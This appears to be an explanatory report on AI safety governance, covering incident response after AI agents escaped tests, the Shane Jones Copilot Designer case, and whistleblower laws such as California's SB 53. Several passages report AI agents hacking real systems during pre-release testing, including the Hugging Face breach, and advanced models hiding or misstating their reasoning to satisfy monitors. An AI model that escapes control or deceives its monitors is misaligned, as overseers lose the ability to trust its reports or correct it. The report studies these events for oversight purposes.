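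OpenAI has since changed its policy. By 26 February it was saying that the changes would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Yousif reported for the BBC, in *OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting*, that the company also promised stronger safety measures in an open letter to Canadian officials, who had criticised its silence and believed the attack could have been prevented.

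The officials may be right, since the police would have had eight months to look into the user, but nobody can know what they would have found. OpenAI's statement about its new policy is hard to assess, because anyone who describes a rule after a tragedy will make sure the rule covers it. It would be more useful to know how many accounts OpenAI now refers to the police each year, and how many of those users the police consider dangerous.

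The company was also largely free to set the threshold itself. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that Parliament had failed to make clear in law what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. So a dozen employees and their managers had to weigh a stranger's privacy against the safety of a town. A duty to consult an independent expert in borderline cases would have given them a third option besides calling the police or telling no one.

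### What a larger company could copy

Other companies' models have also escaped from tests, as OpenAI's did. Axios noted that Meta and Anthropic both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Other companies that test capable agents, such as Google or Microsoft, should expect the same.

The lesson of late May, when OpenAI failed to connect what one team had seen with what another was investigating, applies even more strongly to these larger companies. Google has far more teams, in more divisions, and has moved them around more often. A shared record of odd behaviour by AI agents, which responders could search during an incident, would take few resources. Engineers would have to record things that seemed trivial at the time, so the reporting form should take a minute to fill in and include a box for "don't know what this is".

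Large companies could also copy the rules on stopping and restarting a test. The person on call should be able to stop the test without permission. Someone who was not responsible for finishing it should have to approve the restart, and should ask why the models misbehaved as well as whether the engineers have fixed the vulnerability.

The 30-minute rule is harder to apply to live products. OpenAI uses it for its own training and tests, where an unnecessary pause mainly costs OpenAI money. If Microsoft paused its office assistant for every customer whenever its staff could not disprove an alert, it would interrupt the work of people who had nothing to do with the problem. Attackers might also learn to trigger alerts to shut the service down. A company with a live product needs controls that can turn off one feature or cut off one customer, and it has to build them before an incident.

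A single control room would also be harder to build at a company with hundreds of AI products. OpenAI connected its research systems, which belong to one organisation, whereas each product division at Google would have to let a central team switch off products that earn money. Google could start with the research systems where it trains and tests unreleased models, because they most resemble OpenAI's and have no customers.

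Large companies have some advantages. Microsoft's response centre already sorts thousands of reports a year, so it has experienced staff and established routines that a younger company has to develop during a crisis. A large company may also know more about a threatening user, who might use its email, search engine and chatbot. Its staff could judge the danger better if they combined the records from these services, but to do so they would have to search the private messages of many harmless people.

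## How staff can raise a concern when the normal route fails

A decision maker may understand a finding and launch the product anyway. An employee who thinks this is a mistake can accept the decision or take the concern to someone else. The personal risk usually increases the further outside the product team the employee takes the concern, and legal protection depends heavily on the kind of danger involved.

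### Six places to take a concern

Suppose the tester sees the health chatbot's tenfold dosing error again after the engineers thought they had fixed it, but the product head refuses to delay Thursday's launch. The table lists where the tester could go next at a large American company.

| Option | Who receives the concern | Reply due | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-level manager | The boss of the manager who said no | None, though most would answer | A resentful manager who still sets the employee's pay |
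| Ethics or legal office | Compliance staff or company lawyers | Whatever company policy promises | Quiet retaliation that is hard to prove |
| Anonymous channel | Usually compliance staff, through a hotline or web form | Monthly updates on some severe AI risks under California law; otherwise company policy | Colleagues may guess who wrote the report |
| The board | Directors or one of their committees | Usually none | A reputation for going over executives' heads |
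| A regulator | For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | Often only an acknowledgement | Dismissal, with legal protection only for some subjects |
| The press | A reporter | None | Dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality |

The skip-level manager can act fastest and may be the only person on the list who could change Thursday's launch. But that manager may have promised the same date to someone higher up. Ethics and legal offices have no launch to protect, but the lawyers represent the company, so a tester who wants advice about their own position needs a different lawyer.

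Leaving a name off a report may not keep its author anonymous. If only four people tested the chatbot in Spanish, an unsigned report about the doses it gave in Spanish has four possible authors. Investigators also need to ask the author questions, so a good system lets them exchange messages without revealing the author's name.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of listed companies' boards to give employees a way to complain anonymously about accounting. Congress has made no such rule for AI safety, so an employee at Microsoft or Google who thinks a chatbot could cause a child to be poisoned may have no statutory route to the directors.

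A regulator can demand documents and punish a company, but rarely within days. Reporters can get quicker results. Meta, for example, removed its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them. But Google dismissed Blake Lemoine for breaching confidentiality after he took his claims about LaMDA outside the company. The DeepMind staff who objected to their team's move in 2026 told their managers first, and the public learned of it only through a newspaper.

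### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager who had been at Microsoft for more than six years, tried nearly all of these options within about three months. He had been testing Copilot Designer, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to generate pictures from written descriptions. According to CNBC, he did not work on the product and tested it in his own time.

He was most worried about harmful images nobody had asked for. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman beside the wreck. The tool also gave him images of demons about to eat an infant and Darth Vader standing next to mutilated children, Windows Central reported. His other complaints, listed in ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, included political bias, underage drinking and the misuse of trademarks. CNBC tried the tool and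 got similar images, so there is little doubt that the problem was real.

Jones reported his concerns inside Microsoft in December 2023. According to CNBC, the company acknowledged them and referred him to OpenAI. When he got no reply from there, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he did. In January he wrote to members of Congress, and in February he met Senate staff.

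He also repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating in app stores. Fortune (2024) reported that he sent letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024. He told the FTC that the company was marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite known risks. He asked the board for an independent investigation, and according to CNBC he wanted it to include how Microsoft handled reports of responsible AI incidents. He described his work as red teaming in his letter to the board, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee*.

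The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined further comment. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, appreciated Jones's testing and had "robust internal reporting channels" that it encouraged staff to use. It also said it had arranged for him to meet product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI. IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024) attributes his decision to go public to a lack of internal response. If those meetings took place, Jones had received some response, but neither of the changes he wanted.

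His first report may have stalled because the companies treated it as a security question. In December he had described a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards, and OpenAI and Microsoft both later said that the technique did not bypass their safety systems. That answer did not help a parent whose child types "car accident" and gets a sexualised picture without bypassing anything.

Within days of the March letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts from CNBC's reporting, but "car accident" still produced gruesome pictures. Microsoft could reasonably have refused to withdraw a popular product because it sometimes produced disturbing images. Its failure to change the age rating is harder to defend, since the company could have changed it easily and reversed the change once the filters improved.

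There seems to be no public report that Microsoft punished Jones or that its board answered him. His case suggests that publicity can get a quick response when internal reports do not, though the response may be limited to the examples a journalist has published.

### What stops other engineers

Few employees go as far as Jones did. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb studied what software engineers do about ethical concerns. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, including some who worked for non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. They let people name their own concerns instead of asking about a fixed principle such as fairness.

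Staff had concerns about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, ranging from a simple bug to whether their industry should exist. Some raised the problem with their managers or proposed a fix, and others refused the work or left. The obstacles included their own insecurity and their organisation's incentives. Losing a job is a much greater threat to someone whose visa or mortgage depends on it.

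Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Much ethics training helps engineers recognise ethical problems, but the researchers concluded that engineers also need collective power to get those problems fixed. Although the study has the usual limits of interview research, it raises doubts about responding to every failure with more training.

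Two later studies examine who speaks up. In *Power and Play* (2024), researchers had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. Whether people felt able to criticise depended partly on power within the group and on what they thought was in scope. For example, a tester who has learned that loneliness is out of scope may never mention the widower who puts off seeing a doctor.

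*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports that software practitioners from marginalised groups, including women and disabled people, raised ethical concerns more often than others. Ali and colleagues earlier found that raising problems was riskier for people from such groups. If both findings are generally true, companies may be losing reports from the employees most likely to notice problems.

### What SB 53 requires

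California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of AI companies rights that do not depend on company policy. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million counts as large and has extra duties.

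The special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

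A risk is catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
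- evading the control of its developer or user

The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish these disclosures or use a contract to prevent them. This protection does not cover an employee who gives the same information to a reporter.

A large developer must also provide a reasonable way for covered employees to report such concerns anonymously. Each month, it must tell the employee who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

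These duties would make it difficult for managers to suppress a serious warning indefinitely. They are less useful when a launch is days away, because the first update may take a month and the directors may not hear about the concern for three months. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could apparently report every month that the case is still under review. The law also gives the employee no right to appeal to the board if the company closes the case.

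An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under rules of proof that favour the employee. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

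*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law for its secure reporting channel and for requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. But the law does not cover contractors, who were removed from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a significant gap because companies such as Microsoft rely on outside firms for some of their red teaming.

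It can also be hard to tell which companies have to comply. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one. Google, Microsoft and Meta easily meet the revenue test, and Google's newest models have almost certainly passed the computing threshold. Employees should not have to estimate a training run's computing power to find out whether the law applies.

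### What an ordinary team finds

Most responsible AI employees could work for years without seeing anything that meets the test for catastrophic risk. The tenfold dose doesn't meet it, because a wrong answer about paracetamol is not a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. Even if the chatbot's answers poisoned 60 children over six months, the poisonings would be separate incidents. The pictures that Jones reported don't meet the test either, nor does a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants or a chatbot that makes a widower dependent on it.

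The special protection also excludes some staff because of their job duties. A tester who looks for bias in image generators, for example, may have no responsibility for critical safety incidents. If that tester noticed an agent trying to escape its test environment, the protection might not apply, however serious the danger.

The second ground for a report, a breach of the transparency rules, does not require an employee to show that a model is dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons and then skipped the test, a covered employee could report this. The rules also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee could not use this ground to report ordinary bias or a wrong dose unless the framework covered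 them.

California's older whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It could cover a report about the recruitment tool, because age discrimination in hiring is illegal. It less clearly covers a report about the dose error because, although the error could kill someone, a tester may not be able to name a law that the company would break by launching.

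*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case that may fall into the same gap. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rules of proof are designed for this kind of dispute, but she probably could not have used them because her reported concerns were not about a catastrophe.

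The high threshold makes more sense as a limit on what a state attorney general's office must investigate than as a limit on who is protected from dismissal. The office does not have the staff to judge every complaint about a chatbot, and many minor reports could hide a serious one. But California could protect the tester who reports the dose to a manager without requiring the attorney general to do anything.

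### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois copied much of California's approach in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. California's SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* both include an anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, in almost identical wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless presents all three as an advance on California. Illinois also adopted California's narrow definition of a covered employee.

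The actual differences between the Illinois and California laws are smaller. Staff in Illinois can also report to the state agency that administers the law. The Illinois law's whistleblower section does not include California's rules on proof and court orders, though Illinois lawmakers also strengthened the state's general whistleblower law. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need annual independent audits of their compliance. Auditors could check whether anyone answers reports sent through the anonymous channel.

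New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers dropped the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They kept a requirement that developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). California allows 15 days, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

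A tester with an ordinary safety concern may still be better off in New York. Sayidali and colleagues note that most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York's general law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The tester could argue that a tenfold dose for a toddler is such a danger, without having to show that there were 50 victims or that a law was broken.

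Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must give the executives responsible for severe risks enough staff, information and computing power. The Code's provisions on staff concerns are looser. The text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists non-retaliation only as an example of good practice, along with telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and surveying them anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are a good idea because a lack of complaints could mean either that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to raise them.

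The Code is stronger on incidents that have already happened. A company must normally report within two days if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for even a single death and within 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. If one of the most advanced models gave the fatal dose through the chatbot, its developer would have to report the death even though the Code does not cover the chatbot. In California, the same death would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

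Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* expresses concern that the Code and the AI Act could slow AI in Europe. Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is binding through national laws, and the AI Act extends it to reports of AI Act breaches. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff, including contractors and former employees, can also go straight to the authorities. The Directive protects disclosure to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Its main limitation is that the report must generally concern a breach of EU law, so an employee who reports something dangerous but legal may have no protection.

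| Rules | Staff concerns covered | What the employee hears back |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Monthly updates from large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act | Monthly updates from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | None; the state's general whistleblower law applies | Nothing specified |
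| EU Code of Practice | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Nothing specified |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback within three months |

### The proposed federal law

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter. That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote, but it was still only a proposal in August.

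The bill would protect employees who warn the government or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. A warning about the tenfold dose would have a good chance of qualifying. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. Companies could not force the dispute into private arbitration, which would keep it from the public. The defence bill version also covers contractors.

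A federal law would help most with cases like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had recognised the danger in May 2026 and warned a federal agency. SB 53 might have, since the agents were evading control, but the employee would have needed reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe, and the actual breach did not kill anyone.

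### Company policies and agreements to keep quiet

Companies can promise more than the law requires. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Its framework for the most capable models lets employees raise concerns about AI governance through existing reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. Jones's concerns would qualify, but he already had ways to report them in 2023. He needed someone to give him a decision with reasons, and a way to challenge it.

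In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and it has an anonymous hotline. Its newer procedure for disclosing safety incidents also lets employees who have been overruled go to senior leaders. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

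Anthropic made that promise after a dispute at OpenAI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, makes the same complaint and reports that 22 groups backed the federal bill.

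The companies do not appear to publish how many AI safety concerns they receive through these channels, how long they take to answer or how often a concern changes a decision. A company could release those numbers without identifying anyone.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep many safety findings private. Others could use a detailed account of how to get past a filter to do it themselves. Test records can contain users' private conversations, and rivals could learn a lot from an unreleased model's results. Confidentiality can also make internal reviews more honest. A reviewer who expects a memo to reach the press may write it more cautiously, or make a phone call instead and leave no record for the next reviewer.

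California's lawmakers accepted much of this argument. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, and employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests.

But most of these reasons only justify limiting who hears about a finding. An attorney general can read about a dangerous prompt without publishing it. The reasons are weakest for non-disparagement agreements, because saying that a company has become careless doesn't reveal a trade secret.

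The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies could protect their secrets. They wanted an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and argued that staff should be free to go public only if no such process existed or the process had failed. It is hard to settle who should decide that it has failed. Microsoft could cite Jones's meetings as evidence that its process was working, while Jones could cite the unchanged product as evidence that it wasn't. Neither should be the judge, and an outside body that could see the test results and keep them confidential would be better placed. The California attorney general has that role, but only for a narrow set of dangers.

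Employees can also be wrong, as Lemoine almost certainly was about the strength of his evidence. A mistaken story in the press can do a company lasting damage, while a mistaken report to a regulator takes up some of its time. It therefore makes sense for the law to strongly protect people who go to regulators and to attach conditions to protection for those who go to reporters, provided the regulators respond.

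### Staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, staff concerns about the most powerful models reached the press on a larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

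The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. This would make escalation harder, because testers rely on that reasoning to recognise many findings.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for this kind of story, but they were anonymous and some worked outside the two companies. The story therefore can't show what share of employees agreed with them.

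Executives at both companies had evidently heard the general concern. Sam Altman had publicly endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead had written that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". The employees worried about what executives would do with this knowledge. Some feared that leaders would put profits first, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

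OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports that point, since unreleased models carried it out.

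SB 53 applies to some of these internal risks. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A covered employee who thought a summary was seriously misleading could report it to the attorney general and keep their legal protection, which they would probably lose by going to a reporter. It isn't known how many employees have reported to the attorney general. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about these disclosures, and the first should give some idea of whether employees trust this route.
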